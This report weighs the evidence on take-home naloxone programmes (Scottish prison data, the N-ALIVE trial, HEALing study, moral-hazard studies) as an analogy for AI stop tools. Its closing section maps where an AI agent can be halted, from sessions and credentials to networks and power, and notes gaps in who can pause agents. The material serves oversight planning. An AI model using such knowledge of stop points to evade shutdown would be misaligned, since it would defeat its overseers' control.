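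Bird, McAuley and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Scotland's National Naloxone Programme for reducing opioid‐related deaths*, measured the share of all opioid deaths that happened within four weeks of release from prison. It fell from 9.8% in 2006–10 (193 of 1,970) to 6.3% in 2011–13 (76 of 1,212), a 36% reduction. Within the later period, the share fell each year as the programme issued more kits, from 8.4% in 2011 to 4.7% in 2013. They estimate that 42 fewer people died within four weeks of release than if the share had stayed at its 2006–10 level, with a confidence interval of 19 to 65. All four researchers sat on the programme's advisory group.

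The share of opioid deaths that came soon after release fell at first because the number of those deaths fell, from about 39 a year to 25, while total opioid deaths barely moved, from an average of 394 a year to 404. Later, a steep rise in total deaths also lowered the share. Over the whole decade from 2011 to 2020, 4.4% of opioid deaths (281 of 6,439) followed a recent release, which is 55% below the old share. But the number of these deaths averaged 28 a year, which is only 27% below the old number, and it was slightly higher after 2013 than in the programme's first three years.

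Something other than naloxone may have helped newly released prisoners. From February 2011, a new law discouraged prison sentences of three months or less, which could have changed who was in prison. The share of new prisoners who tested positive for opiates fell from 36% to 33%. Bird and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

The researchers have some evidence against a general improvement. People leaving hospital are another high-risk group, and their share of opioid deaths stayed at about 9%. Every Scottish prison offered naloxone on release, while the researchers were still urging hospital doctors to prescribe it at discharge. This contrast suggests that giving people kits on release from prison made a difference, though a change in sentencing could also explain it.

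Under the programme, opioid deaths in the twelve weeks after release fell from 53 a year to 45. The share of these deaths that occurred in the first four weeks fell from 73% to 56%, which Bird and colleagues treat as a sign that naloxone acted on the most dangerous period. However, part of that fall in share came from a rise in deaths in weeks five to twelve, from about 14 a year to 20.

### North Carolina, Chicago and San Francisco

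Researchers in North Carolina compared death rates before and after naloxone distribution in the 38 counties with the most opioid overdoses. They estimated that the kits averted 352 deaths in three years, at a cost of $1,605 per death averted, according to Fischer and colleagues. Because nobody can identify the people who were saved, researchers subtract the deaths that occurred from the number they think would have occurred without the kits, so the estimate is only as accurate as that prediction.

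Yearly overdose deaths in Cook County, which contains Chicago, rose 2.4-fold over four years, then fell 30% in the three years after January 2001. Fischer and colleagues take that month as the start of the city's naloxone programme, although it had been giving out some naloxone since 1996. The study had no comparison area, and drug deaths often fall after a sharp peak.

In San Francisco, people living nearer to a naloxone site had more reversals but no fewer deaths. When fentanyl reached the city, the programme responded quickly, and reported reversals rose by 113% in a year without a significant increase in opioid deaths. Fischer and colleagues count all these local studies as evidence that the programmes work. That overstates the results of the study of distance from naloxone sites, which found no link with deaths.

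### Nine criteria for cause and effect

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations for deciding whether a link between two things is causal when nobody has run an experiment. McDonald and Strang (2016), in *Are take-home naloxone programmes effective?*, applied them to 22 studies of take-home naloxone and concluded that the evidence met all nine.

| Criterion | Question | McDonald and Strang's evidence |
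|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the link strong? | People recovered after at least 2,249 of 2,336 uses |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Reversals in at least 15 cities, states and countries |
| Specificity | Does naloxone reverse only opioid overdoses? | It did nothing for a person poisoned by cocaine |
| Temporality | Did distribution come before the benefit? | Deaths fell afterwards in Chicago and Massachusetts |
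| Dose–response | Does more naloxone bring more benefit? | Massachusetts |
| Plausibility | Is there a biological mechanism? | Naloxone blocks opioids at their receptors |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other knowledge? | It fits what is known of how overdoses kill |
| Experiment | Is there experimental evidence? | Massachusetts, as the nearest thing to an experiment |
| Analogy | Do similar measures work? | Adrenaline pens and public defibrillators |

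Several of the nine criteria rest on the same undisputed fact, that naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, so they aren't separate evidence. That fact doesn't establish that handing out kits lowers a population's death rate. For that, the review depends on Chicago, which had no comparison group, and on Massachusetts. McDonald and Strang acknowledge that their evidence for the dose–response and experiment criteria comes from Massachusetts alone. Their figure for the strength criterion also lacks a comparison group.

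The European Union's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, reached a similar conclusion in *Preventing fatal overdoses* (2015). It judged the Massachusetts study to be at low risk of bias and relied on that study alone for its finding about deaths. The two reviews therefore add no independent evidence about deaths to the original paper.

### The prison trial that stopped early

The N-ALIVE trial was meant to settle whether take-home naloxone reduces deaths. Its researchers planned to randomise 56,000 prisoners with a history of injecting heroin, half to leave prison with naloxone and half without. *Randomized controlled pilot trial of naloxone‐on‐release* (Parmar, Strang and colleagues, 2016) describes the pilot they ran first, which randomised 1,685 people in 16 English prisons between May 2012 and December 2014. Everyone was due to receive a sealed pack on release. The packs had the same appearance,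 weight and sound, but only half contained a syringe of naloxone.

The N-ALIVE pilot stopped early because released prisoners were using the naloxone on other people. Bird, Strang and colleagues (2017), in *External data required timely response by the Trial Steering-Data Monitoring Committee*, combined reports from N-ALIVE and Scotland and found that 36 of 53 doses had gone to someone other than the released prisoner. A trial that counts deaths only among people who received packs would miss lives saved among those other people. Some of them might be in the comparison group, which would lower its death rate too. The committee calculated that the main trial would need more than 150,000 prisoners even if no one in the comparison group were saved this way.

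Stopping the trial could leave fewer prisoners with naloxone kits, because English prisons outside the trial did not supply them. Strang, despite his long support for take-home naloxone, drafted the case for continuing. The committee decided that the trial could no longer answer its question and recommended naloxone for all participants still in prison.

The deaths in the trial don't show whether naloxone works, because there were so few that the result could easily be chance. Of the 1,557 people released during the trial, five died of drug-related causes within twelve weeks, about half the number the researchers expected if naloxone had no effect. Four of the five were in the naloxone group, but two of those four had left prison without their packs.

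The pilot did produce useful evidence about how people use kits. Among participants who returned to prison and filled in a questionnaire, 71% of the naloxone group had carried their kit in the first weeks after release, and 21% reported that they or someone else had received naloxone before an ambulance or doctor arrived, compared with 9% of the comparison group. This suggests that handing out kits increases naloxone use, although only people who had gone back to prison filled in the questionnaire.

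A trial of AI stop tools could have the same problem. If a bank used the tool to shut down a faulty agent and warned other banks that use the same model, a study comparing banks with and without the tool would understate its benefit.

### The HEALing Communities Study

The largest trial to include naloxone randomised whole communities, which avoids much of the problem that ended N-ALIVE. It covered 67 communities with 8.2 million adults in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio. Researchers assigned 34 to receive help at once and 33 to wait. *Implementation of mobile medical units for naloxone distribution and MOUD linkage* describes how a local coalition in each of the 34 chose from a menu of measures. Each coalition had to adopt at least one measure from each of five groups: naloxone distribution with training, wider access to methadone or buprenorphine treatment, help reaching that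 treatment, help staying in it, and safer opioid prescribing.

From July 2021 to June 2022, there were 47.2 opioid deaths per 100,000 adults in the communities that received the package and 51.7 in those that waited. After adjustment, the death rate was 9% lower with the package, but the confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 9% higher, so the trial did not show that the package reduced deaths. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* (2024) names Covid-19 and the spread of fentanyl as factors that probably weakened the effect.

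This result doesn't show whether naloxone reduces deaths, because the trial tested a package of measures and naloxone's contribution can't be separated from the rest. In addition, only 38% of the measures were in place before the comparison period began, and some of the waiting communities adopted similar measures on their own, according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine's *communities that heal intervention does not reduce opioid related mortality*. Communities eventually carried out 615 of their 806 chosen strategies, according to *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths*, but many of these came too late to affect the count of deaths.

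The waiting communities also had plenty of naloxone by 2021, since nearly every state already let pharmacies supply it under a standing order. The trial therefore compared communities that had some naloxone with communities that had somewhat more, along with other changes. Its result is hard to reconcile with the claim that stepping up local efforts halves deaths within a year or two, but it is consistent with extra naloxone reducing deaths by 5% or 10%, or not at all.

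### From a kit to a life saved

Models partly make up for the missing evidence by multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for a kit to save someone. To plan their trial, the N-ALIVE team assumed that someone else is present at 80% of overdoses, that 75% of released prisoners would have their kit with them in the first four weeks after release, and that a bystander would find and use it half the time. Multiplying these gives 30%, the reduction in deaths they hoped to detect.

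The example below applies the same reasoning to 1,000 opioid overdoses in a city. The 50% chance that a kit is at hand is a guess, set between the 20% of drug users who carry naloxone in the pooled surveys and the 90% of overdoses in NalPORS at which somebody had it.

| Step | Assumed chance | Overdoses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else is present | 80% | 800 |
| A kit is at hand | 50% | 400 |
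| The bystander uses it in time | 80% | 320 |
| The person would otherwise have died | 5% | 16 |

Naloxone would reduce deaths among the 1,000 people from 50 to 34, or by 32%. The city's programme could truthfully report 320 reversals, but it would have saved 16 lives.

Because the chances multiply, a low chance at any one step limits how many lives the programme can save. If a kit is at hand only 20% of the time, the programme saves about six lives instead of 16, however good the training is. The last step, the risk of death without naloxone, is also very uncertain. Returning prisoners in N-ALIVE described 61 overdoses they had witnessed, of which nine (15%) were fatal. At that risk, the same 320 reversals would save 48 people.

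The example probably overstates how many people naloxone saves, because it assumes that potentially fatal overdoses are as likely to have a witness as other overdoses. In fact, people who overdose alone are more likely to die. If only half of the 50 potentially fatal overdoses have a witness, naloxone saves 10 people.

An AI stop tool would likewise prevent serious harm only if staff noticed the fault, had access to the control and used it in time, and if the system had been about to cause such harm. Counts of successful shutdowns would therefore exaggerate the harm prevented, as counts of naloxone reversals do.

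### What kits cost, and how many a region needs

The best-known cost model comes from Phillip Coffin and Sean Sullivan's 2013 paper, *Cost-effectiveness of distributing naloxone to heroin users for lay overdose reversal*. They simulated American heroin users with and without naloxone distribution. In their main analysis, distribution prevented 6% of overdose deaths, or one death for every 227 kits (range 71 to 716). Distribution cost $438 for each additional year of life in good health, far below the $50,000 that American analysts often treat as the limit of good value. Even when they assumed that few overdoses had witnesses and that naloxone was expensive, rarely used and barely effective, the cost was about $14,000.

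Scotland's programme also appears to have been good value. It issued 11,898 kits from 2011 to 2013, at a prescription cost of about £225,000. If it prevented 42 deaths, that is roughly £5,400 per death prevented. That estimate excludes the cost of training, but also any lives saved among people who had not just left prison.

These conclusions are fairly safe because naloxone is so cheap. Even if the models overestimate lives saved several times over, the cost per life saved remains low by the standards of medicine. But the models are not independent evidence that naloxone reduces deaths, because they are built on the assumption that it does and are used only to calculate by how much.

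The N-ALIVE team suggested that a country should issue 9 to 20 times as many naloxone kits each year as it has opioid deaths. Scotland passed the lower target of about 3,600 kits in 2012 but had not reached the upper target of 8,000 by 2013.

Michael Irvine, Oller and colleagues outlined a more detailed model for American states in a 2020 conference abstract. They fitted it separately to states where prescription opioids, heroin or fentanyl dominated, using records of deaths and ambulance calls. Their full paper, *Estimating naloxone need in the USA across fentanyl, heroin, and prescription opioid epidemics* (2022), covered 12 states and set a target of using naloxone in 80% of witnessed overdoses. Only Arizona had enough kits in 2017 to meet it. The state with the greatest need required 1,270 kits a year per 100,000 residents, whereas the Massachusetts study had classed 100 trained people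 per 100,000 as high enrolment. If this model is roughly right, most early programmes were too small to change death rates much.

### Why American deaths have fallen since 2023

More than 111,000 people in the United States died of drug overdoses in the twelve months to July 2023, and over three-quarters of those deaths involved opioids. In May 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that overdose deaths had fallen from about 110,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2024, and opioid deaths from about 83,000 to 55,000. Overdose deaths were about 73,000 in the twelve months to August 2025, according to provisional figures the CDC published in January 2026.

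Naloxone may well have contributed to the fall in deaths, since public programmes had been expanding for years and it became available without a prescription in 2023, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. At one death averted per 227 kits, preventing 28,000 opioid deaths would take more than six million extra kits in a year. Even at the most favourable end of Coffin and Sullivan's range, it would take two million. Fentanyl makes each overdose more dangerous, so a kit may now save more lives than it did in the heroin years, but naloxone distribution also grew throughout the long rise in deaths.

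The drug supply is a stronger candidate. The US Drug Enforcement Administration found in 2024 that five in ten of the counterfeit pills it tested contained a potentially lethal dose of fentanyl, down from seven in ten the year before. Opioid deaths also fell in Canada in 2024, although the country had been distributing naloxone widely since the previous decade. McDonald and Strang note that overdose deaths in Australia dropped during a heroin shortage in 2001, a decade before the country had take-home naloxone.

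Treatment probably explains some of the decline too, because methadone and buprenorphine lower the risk of a fatal overdose. In December 2022, Congress abolished the special registration that doctors needed to prescribe buprenorphine, but the number of patients taking it rose little afterwards. Deaths may also have fallen because so many of the people at highest risk had already died. Nobody has convincingly estimated how much each of these causes contributed.

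### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The studies are easiest to compare by how many kits it takes to prevent one death.

| Basis for the estimate | Kits or trained people per death averted |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts rescues, if one overdose in 20 to 30 is fatal | 178 to 267 |
| Massachusetts death rates, from Walley and colleagues | 57 at most |
| Scottish deaths soon after release, from Bird and colleagues | 283 (183 to 626) |
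| Coffin and Sullivan's model | 227 (71 to 716) |

Three of the four estimates fall in the low hundreds of kits per death averted. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the first estimate and the model rest on similar assumptions about how often overdoses kill. Scotland's figure is in the same range but comes from death records. It may be too high, since it includes every kit issued in the country but only the deaths averted among newly released prisoners.

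The Massachusetts death rates are the outlier, and reviews cite them most. The most likely explanation is that the programme saved lives, but fewer than the adjusted figures imply. The HEALing trial cannot settle the disagreement, because its confidence interval includes both a useful effect of naloxone and no effect.

Naloxone is therefore a precedent for a cheap tool that prevents roughly one death per few hundred kits, while total deaths depend mostly on other things. Even that estimate comes largely from the years before fentanyl displaced heroin. Fentanyl kills faster, which leaves bystanders less time to respond, but it also makes more overdoses fatal without help. The first effect reduces the number of lives a kit saves and the second increases it, and no study has yet measured which is larger.

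## Whether naloxone encouraged riskier drug use

Opponents of take-home naloxone argued that people with an antidote at hand might use more opioids or worry less about what a dealer had sold them. This is called risk compensation, or moral hazard in economics. According to a Cato Institute research brief, Paul LePage vetoed a naloxone access bill when he was governor of Maine because he thought it would encourage drug use.

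People do take more risks in response to some protective measures. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) cites research finding that effective HIV treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners. It also cites a seat belt study that found any increase in risky driving was small compared with the gain in safety. So the question for naloxone is how large any increase in risky drug use is.

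### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Suppose a city has N overdoses a year, and each has a probability p of being fatal, so that Np people die. Naloxone then cuts the risk of death per overdose by a share r, while the number of overdoses rises by a share g. Deaths become N(1 + g) × p(1 − r). This is more than before only if (1 + g)(1 − r) is greater than 1, which means

g > r / (1 − r)

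For example, if 5% of overdoses are fatal, 1,000 overdoses cause 50 deaths. If naloxone cuts the fatality rate by 20%, to 4%, then 1,250 overdoses cause 50 deaths. Total deaths therefore rise only if overdoses increase by more than 25%.

| Cut in the risk of death per overdose | Rise in overdoses that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 6% (about what Coffin and Sullivan's model implies) | 6.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
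| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

If naloxone makes overdoses only slightly less deadly, a rise in overdoses of almost the same proportion would cancel the benefit. A programme that makes overdoses 6% less deadly would therefore increase deaths only if overdoses rose by more than about 6%. That might happen if drug users greatly overestimated how well naloxone protected them.

The formula assumes that the extra overdoses are no more dangerous than the others. If people also switched to stronger drugs, a smaller rise in overdoses would cancel the benefit. Carelessness would not explain all the extra overdoses, because a person whom naloxone saves can overdose again. If that person dies a year later, the long-run count of deaths is the same as without naloxone, but they have lived another year.

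### Doleac and Mukherjee's natural experiment

Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee, two American economists, tested the argument by using differences in when states passed naloxone access laws. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in an outcome after a state passes a law and subtracts the change over the same period in states without one. This removes national trends and leaves the effect of the law, provided that the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. They also adjusted for a straight-line trend in each state and for other opioid laws, and in most analyses for police numbers.

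They treated each state's law as starting when the state allowed third-party prescribing or standing orders. Most places had no local records of naloxone distribution, and nobody can directly observe how much heroin people in a city use, so they used indirect measures. Most of the data covered urban areas from 2010 to 2015.

| Measure | Change after a naloxone access law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for naloxone | 7% more |
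| Google searches for drug rehabilitation | 1.4% fewer (weak evidence) |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | 17% more |
| Arrests for selling opioids | 27% more |
| Opioid-related emergency room visits | 15% more |
| Opioid-related theft | 30% more (weak evidence) |
| All theft | No significant change |
| Opioid deaths | No significant change |

The rise in opioid-related theft is tiny in absolute terms, at 0.4 extra thefts a month per million residents. It is more worrying that emergency visits rose and deaths did not fall. Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that naloxone made each use of opioids safer, but that people responded by using more, or using stronger drugs, which cancelled out the benefit.

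The results varied by region. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14% after a naloxone access law, and fentanyl deaths by 84%, though the evidence for the fentanyl figure was weak. Opioid deaths rose in the South and fell in the Northeast and West, but none of these three changes was statistically significant. Deaths also seemed to rise more in places with little drug treatment. That pattern is plausible because treatment seems to reduce harm from drug use. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (2026) cites a New Jersey study in which drug-related emergency visits fell by 6.5% when a treatment facility opened.

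In the paper's checks, the laws had no apparent effect on deaths from suicide, heart disease or car crashes. This is reassuring, because those deaths would probably have changed if the states with laws had simply been in wider decline. But the regional results depend heavily on single states. Without New York, the fall in deaths in the Northeast becomes a rise larger than the Midwest's. Without Michigan, the Midwest's rise shrinks by about a third and is no longer significant. Without Ohio, the Midwest's extra emergency visits almost disappear but its rise in deaths gets larger, although the two should move together if riskier drug use were driving both.

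The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If overdoses rose by 15%, as emergency visits did, and deaths stayed level, the formula implies that naloxone cut the risk of death per overdose by 13%. The laws probably supplied far too little naloxone for that. Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, estimate that before 2016, laws letting pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription led to about 1.4 extra pharmacy sales per 100,000 residents each quarter. At one death averted per 227 kits, those extra sales would prevent about 0.25% of opioid deaths.

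In some places, community programmes handed out many more kits than pharmacies did. Doleac and Mukherjee point to North Carolina, where one organisation distributed kits to more than 27,000 people in the three years after the state's naloxone law. In a state of about ten million people, distribution on that scale might prevent 4% of deaths, well short of 13%.

Publicity about naloxone could have made drug users careless even if few kits were available. In that case, with little naloxone to reverse the additional overdoses, deaths would have risen by nearly 15%. The paper reports a similar rise in the Midwest, but it did not happen nationally. Something other than naloxone, such as the spread of fentanyl, could also have raised emergency visits and deaths in the Midwest.

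### The critics and the authors' answers

The working paper caused an uproar when it appeared in March 2018. Some critics resorted to personal abuse, and some argued in effect that nobody should publish such a finding, which is a bad argument against any result. The better critics questioned the data and the method.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018) that he was generally suspicious of arguments in which an indirect effect outweighs the direct one. He saw no clear pattern in the paper's graphs when he ignored the fitted curves, and warned that strong trends over time could make this kind of comparison misleading. He also objected to the paper calling survivors' continued drug use an unintended effect, because the laws are meant to keep drug users alive.

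In *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018), Doleac and Mukherjee answered several objections with new analyses. Their replacement graphs showed flat lines before each law and increases afterwards. Adjusting for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, barely changed the results. Critics had also disputed the dates of some laws, so Doleac and Mukherjee tried earlier dates in five states and got nearly identical results.

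Doleac and Mukherjee responded less convincingly to the criticism that the laws might not have increased access to naloxone much. They replied that a law with no effect on access would push their estimates towards zero, so finding effects suggested that the laws had increased access. This is true if the comparison between states is otherwise sound. If it isn't, a large estimated effect from a law that barely changed the supply of naloxone is a reason to suspect another cause.

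Emergency visits are also an ambiguous measure. The blog Notes On Liberty pointed out that people who would once have overdosed without medical care might now receive naloxone and go to hospital, which is an improvement. Doleac and Mukherjee had anticipated this, and argued that deaths should then have fallen. But if the laws prevented only about 1% of deaths, nobody could have detected the fall, and a modest increase in how often people called an ambulance could have produced extra visits.

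Another weakness was that the economists could not adjust for the spread of fentanyl because the data were too unreliable, according to a critique in The Conversation. It added that deaths kept rising in places where naloxone was not widely available, including New Hampshire and the Ohio county that contains Cleveland. Naloxone is unlikely to have caused the increases in those places. The paper also mentioned "naloxone parties", where people supposedly took opioids with an antidote at the ready, but the critique in EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, said that nobody had ever verified one.

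The final version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), kept the main findings but was more cautious. Its title no longer included "moral hazard", and its abstract no longer mentioned the rise in Midwestern deaths. The paper concluded that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but may do little to reduce total deaths without other measures. Even the 2018 version did not recommend restricting naloxone.

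The most serious challenge came later, in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* by Alexeev (2026). He tried to reproduce the results and reported that some law dates were wrong, that nobody could verify the origin of the Google data, and that the statistical tests were invalid. After correcting these problems, he used a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to the usual two, and found no increase in opioid-related emergency admissions.

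Alexeev told Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, that the hospital data had missing quarters in 15 states and did not match the original paper in another 10 (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*). West Virginia and Pennsylvania, both hit hard by overdoses, were missing altogether. He described his own result as "a very precise zero".

Alexeev's work removes the strongest evidence that naloxone laws increased risky drug use. It doesn't show that the laws saved lives, and emergency admissions could have stayed flat despite some extra overdoses if more people recovered at home.

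### Why studies of the same laws disagree

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, compared states from 1999 to 2014 and linked naloxone access laws to a 9–10% fall in opioid deaths. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they also reported that the laws did not increase recreational use of prescription painkillers, which is evidence against risk compensation in a wider group than people who inject heroin.

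Much of the disagreement between Rees and colleagues and Doleac and Mukherjee arises because the two papers largely measured different laws. The fall in deaths that Rees and colleagues found seems to come from states that passed laws before 2011. Doleac and Mukherjee's death records start in 2010, so they cover almost no time before those laws. Most states passed their laws in 2014 or later, and the records end in 2015, so they cover very little time afterward.

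Rees and colleagues' estimate also seems too large for the amount of naloxone available. American programmes gave kits to about 152,000 people in the 18 years to June 2014. At one death averted per 227 kits, those kits would have prevented roughly 670 deaths over the whole period, when opioids were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The early states had more than their share of the kits, but a 9% fall probably also reflects other changes in those states. Before 2016, most of the country had too little naloxone for a law to change deaths much in either direction, unless drug users changed their behaviour far more than the supply justified.

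Researchers also disagree about what counts as a naloxone access law. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) counted a state as having one if any of four provisions was in force for most of the year. This grouped states that only protected prescribers from lawsuits with states where anyone could get naloxone from a pharmacist. Peet and colleagues counted only laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription, because earlier research had found that other laws barely changed how much pharmacies dispensed.

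The usual statistical method can also give misleading results when states pass laws at different times, because it partly uses states that already have a law as the comparison group for states that pass one later. If a law's effect grows as naloxone spreads, deaths in the early states are still falling, and the method counts that decline as part of the normal trend. The later laws then look less effective than they are, or even harmful.

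Peet and colleagues used a newer method that avoids this. They estimated each state's usual level of deaths and the national trend using only the periods in which a state had no law. From these estimates they predicted how many deaths states with a law would have had without one, then subtracted the prediction from the actual number. Their data covered 2010 to 2019, and they split the period at February 2016, when the ready-to-use Narcan nasal spray went on sale.

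| Situation | Extra pharmacy naloxone per 100,000 residents per quarter | Change in opioid deaths not involving fentanyl, per 100,000 per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Laws passed before Narcan | About 1.4 | No significant change |
| Narcan arrives in states with a law | About 9 | 0.12 to 0.14 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Laws passed after Narcan | About 12 | 0.60 to 0.64 fewer |

Peet and colleagues argue that the literature is mixed because naloxone access laws worked only once there was a product that untrained people could easily use. They are probably right about supply, which jumped as soon as Narcan arrived. Their case on deaths is weaker, because they estimate 0.15 to 0.25 fewer deaths per 100,000 per quarter in the second year after a pre-Narcan law, which is at least as large as the average effect they credit to Narcan.

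The later effects are again suspiciously large. Dividing the extra sales by the deaths averted gives one life saved for every 20 to 75 packs, whereas most other evidence suggests one for every few hundred kits. The pharmacy data leave out kits from charities, which could explain part of the gap. Fentanyl could explain some of the rest, because Peet and colleagues excluded any death that involved it. If dealers in a state began mixing fentanyl into heroin, the number of deaths counted would fall even if no one had been saved. They found no clear effect of the laws on fentanyl deaths.

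It therefore remains uncertain whether the laws raised or lowered total deaths. But no careful analysis of later data has reproduced the pattern Doleac and Mukherjee described, and treatment data suggest the opposite. After Narcan arrived, states with pharmacy laws recorded about 8.6 more episodes of opioid addiction treatment per 10,000 people a year. The evidence for that increase is weak, and one person can account for several episodes. Still, treatment is a better measure of interest in recovery than Google searches, which fell by 1.4%.

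### What people did after training

Asking drug users about their habits before and after they receive naloxone is a more direct test than comparing states. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, did this with a group of people in Melbourne interviewed about once a year. Only 189 of the group's 1,328 members had suitable interviews both before and after their first training. The researchers compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones and adjusted for changes in income, housing, treatment and recent overdoses.

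| Behaviour | Rate after training compared with before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting any drug | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.20 |
| Injecting opioids | 0.95 | 0.74 to 1.23 |
| Using drugs alone | 1.04 | 0.86 to 1.26 |
| Taking benzodiazepines | 0.96 | 0.69 to 1.33 |

Every interval includes 1, which would mean no change. The simple average rose from 10.0 injections a week before training to 12.9 after, but people with many early interviews count more heavily in the first figure. Comparing each person with themselves removes most of the difference.

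Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also describe a review by Tse and colleagues that found five earlier studies of heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase, and some found small decreases. In one, the average number of days people injected in the past month fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Few of the five adjusted for other changes in people's lives, and people who join a naloxone programme may already be trying to be more careful.

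Interviews suggest why drug users might not treat naloxone as a safety net. *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* reports interviews with ten emergency department patients, eight of whom had been given naloxone before. The patients tended to use opioids more cautiously when naloxone was around, because they feared being thrown into withdrawal. But the sample was very small, and Colledge-Frisby and colleagues cite other American interviews in which some people in residential treatment said that they or their friends had taken more risks, such as injecting heroin laced with fentanyl.

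Training may also make people more careful. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* suggests this as one reason why studies have not found risk compensation among heroin users. It also reports that patients with chronic pain who received naloxone with their opioid prescriptions had fewer opioid-related emergency visits. A before-and-after study of training measures the combined effect of the training and the kit, so the training could hide a small increase in risk caused by the kit.

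### How large an effect could remain

Colledge-Frisby and colleagues conclude that worries about risk compensation appear unfounded, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Their interval for injecting opioids extends to a 23% increase, which would cancel a 19% cut in the risk of death if overdoses rose in proportion. The study makes a very large response unlikely among people in Melbourne who already injected drugs. But it can't rule out a 6% or 10% increase, enough to cancel the modest benefit that most estimates of naloxone's effect imply.

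One argument against such an increase is that it would require drug users to respond roughly one for one to a small change in risk, and most of them dislike naloxone. Alexeev also found no rise in emergency admissions across states. Lower death rates show only that any extra risk-taking caused fewer deaths than naloxone prevented, although studies that link naloxone to lower death rates, such as *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, often present the link as evidence against moral hazard. Some risk compensation probably happens, since a few people report it, but it is unlikely to cancel the benefit.

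There is much less evidence on whether naloxone makes people who have not used opioids less afraid to try them. Fentanyl adds uncertainty, because many people take it without knowing and so cannot weigh its risk.

Most of these studies also followed kit holders, but a kit usually protects someone else. It makes a drug user who owns one safer only if another person is there to use it. The friends and partners of kit holders therefore have the most reason to be less careful, and Colledge-Frisby and colleagues suggest studying drug use among peers. Comparisons between states include these friends and partners but cannot separate them from everyone else.

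AI stop tools could also separate the person who holds the remedy from the people who decide how much risk to take. In the bank with the faulty refund agent, a clerk would hold the stop control, but managers would decide how thoroughly to test the agent and how much money it could move. The managers would be in a similar position to a drug user whose friend carries naloxone. A study of whether stop tools make banks careless would need to measure the managers' decisions as well as how closely the clerk watches the agent.

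## How AI shutdown and rollback work, and when a non-expert should use them

The effect of a stop button depends on which part of an AI agent it stops. An agent has at least two parts, which often run on different companies' computers. The model takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program gives the model its instructions, reads its output and carries out any action it requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, gives the example of sending an email. The model can only produce a request to send it, and the email goes out only if the program with access to the email account acts on that request.

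This makes agents easier to stop than they might seem. The program is conventional software, so taking away its password or closing its account works whatever the model produces. But stopping one part can leave the other running. The program may still carry out requests it has already received after the developer switches off the model, and the model keeps serving everyone else after a shop switches off its program.

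### Where someone can stop an agent

The table lists the places where an AI system can be halted, from the clerk's screen to the power supply. It adapts Perez's list of six sites.

| Where the stop acts | Who can usually act | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's session (one run of one agent) | Frontline operator, if the deployer provides a button | That run | Other copies of the agent, and actions already sent |
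| Its credentials and tools | Deployer's engineers, or an operator with a ready-made switch | Everything the agent does through that account or tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The deployer's application | Deployer's engineers or their cloud company | The whole service, for staff and customers | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| The developer's model service | Developer | Every product that uses the model, unless the developer blocks only one customer | The deployer's program, with requests it has already received |
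| The network | Network operator or cloud company | Everything else that uses the connection | Agents that run elsewhere |
| The data centre or its power | Data centre operator or electricity company | Every customer on those machines | Effects the agent has already had on other systems |

Stops further down the table tend to affect more people, but most levels have both narrow and blunt options. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that a network operator can block a single address or cut off many, and that a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. It advises looking for the least disruptive stop that will work, finding out who controls it and how to reach them, and checking afterwards that it worked.

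A local stop can be very simple. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, says, "You literally unplug a cable." He considers a global stop almost impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) treats shutting down networks and power stations as a response to potential catastrophes, and warns that losing power could cut off people's life support. No one is proposing to give frontline deployers, such as shop clerks, that kind of control.

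Much of the technology for narrower stops already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that fifteen already had a commercial basis. However, they work well only if the deployer cooperates and the users are not highly skilled attackers. They also depend on who runs the model. If a deployer downloads an open-weight model, whose files are public, and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no service to switch off, so the deployer has to provide every stop.

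Even when the developer runs the model, it may be unclear whom to call. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a leading developer might control the coding agents its own staff use. The documents named someone who could expand an agent's use but nobody who could pause or restrict it. Developers may well have such a person, but a deployer should find out who it is before an emergency.

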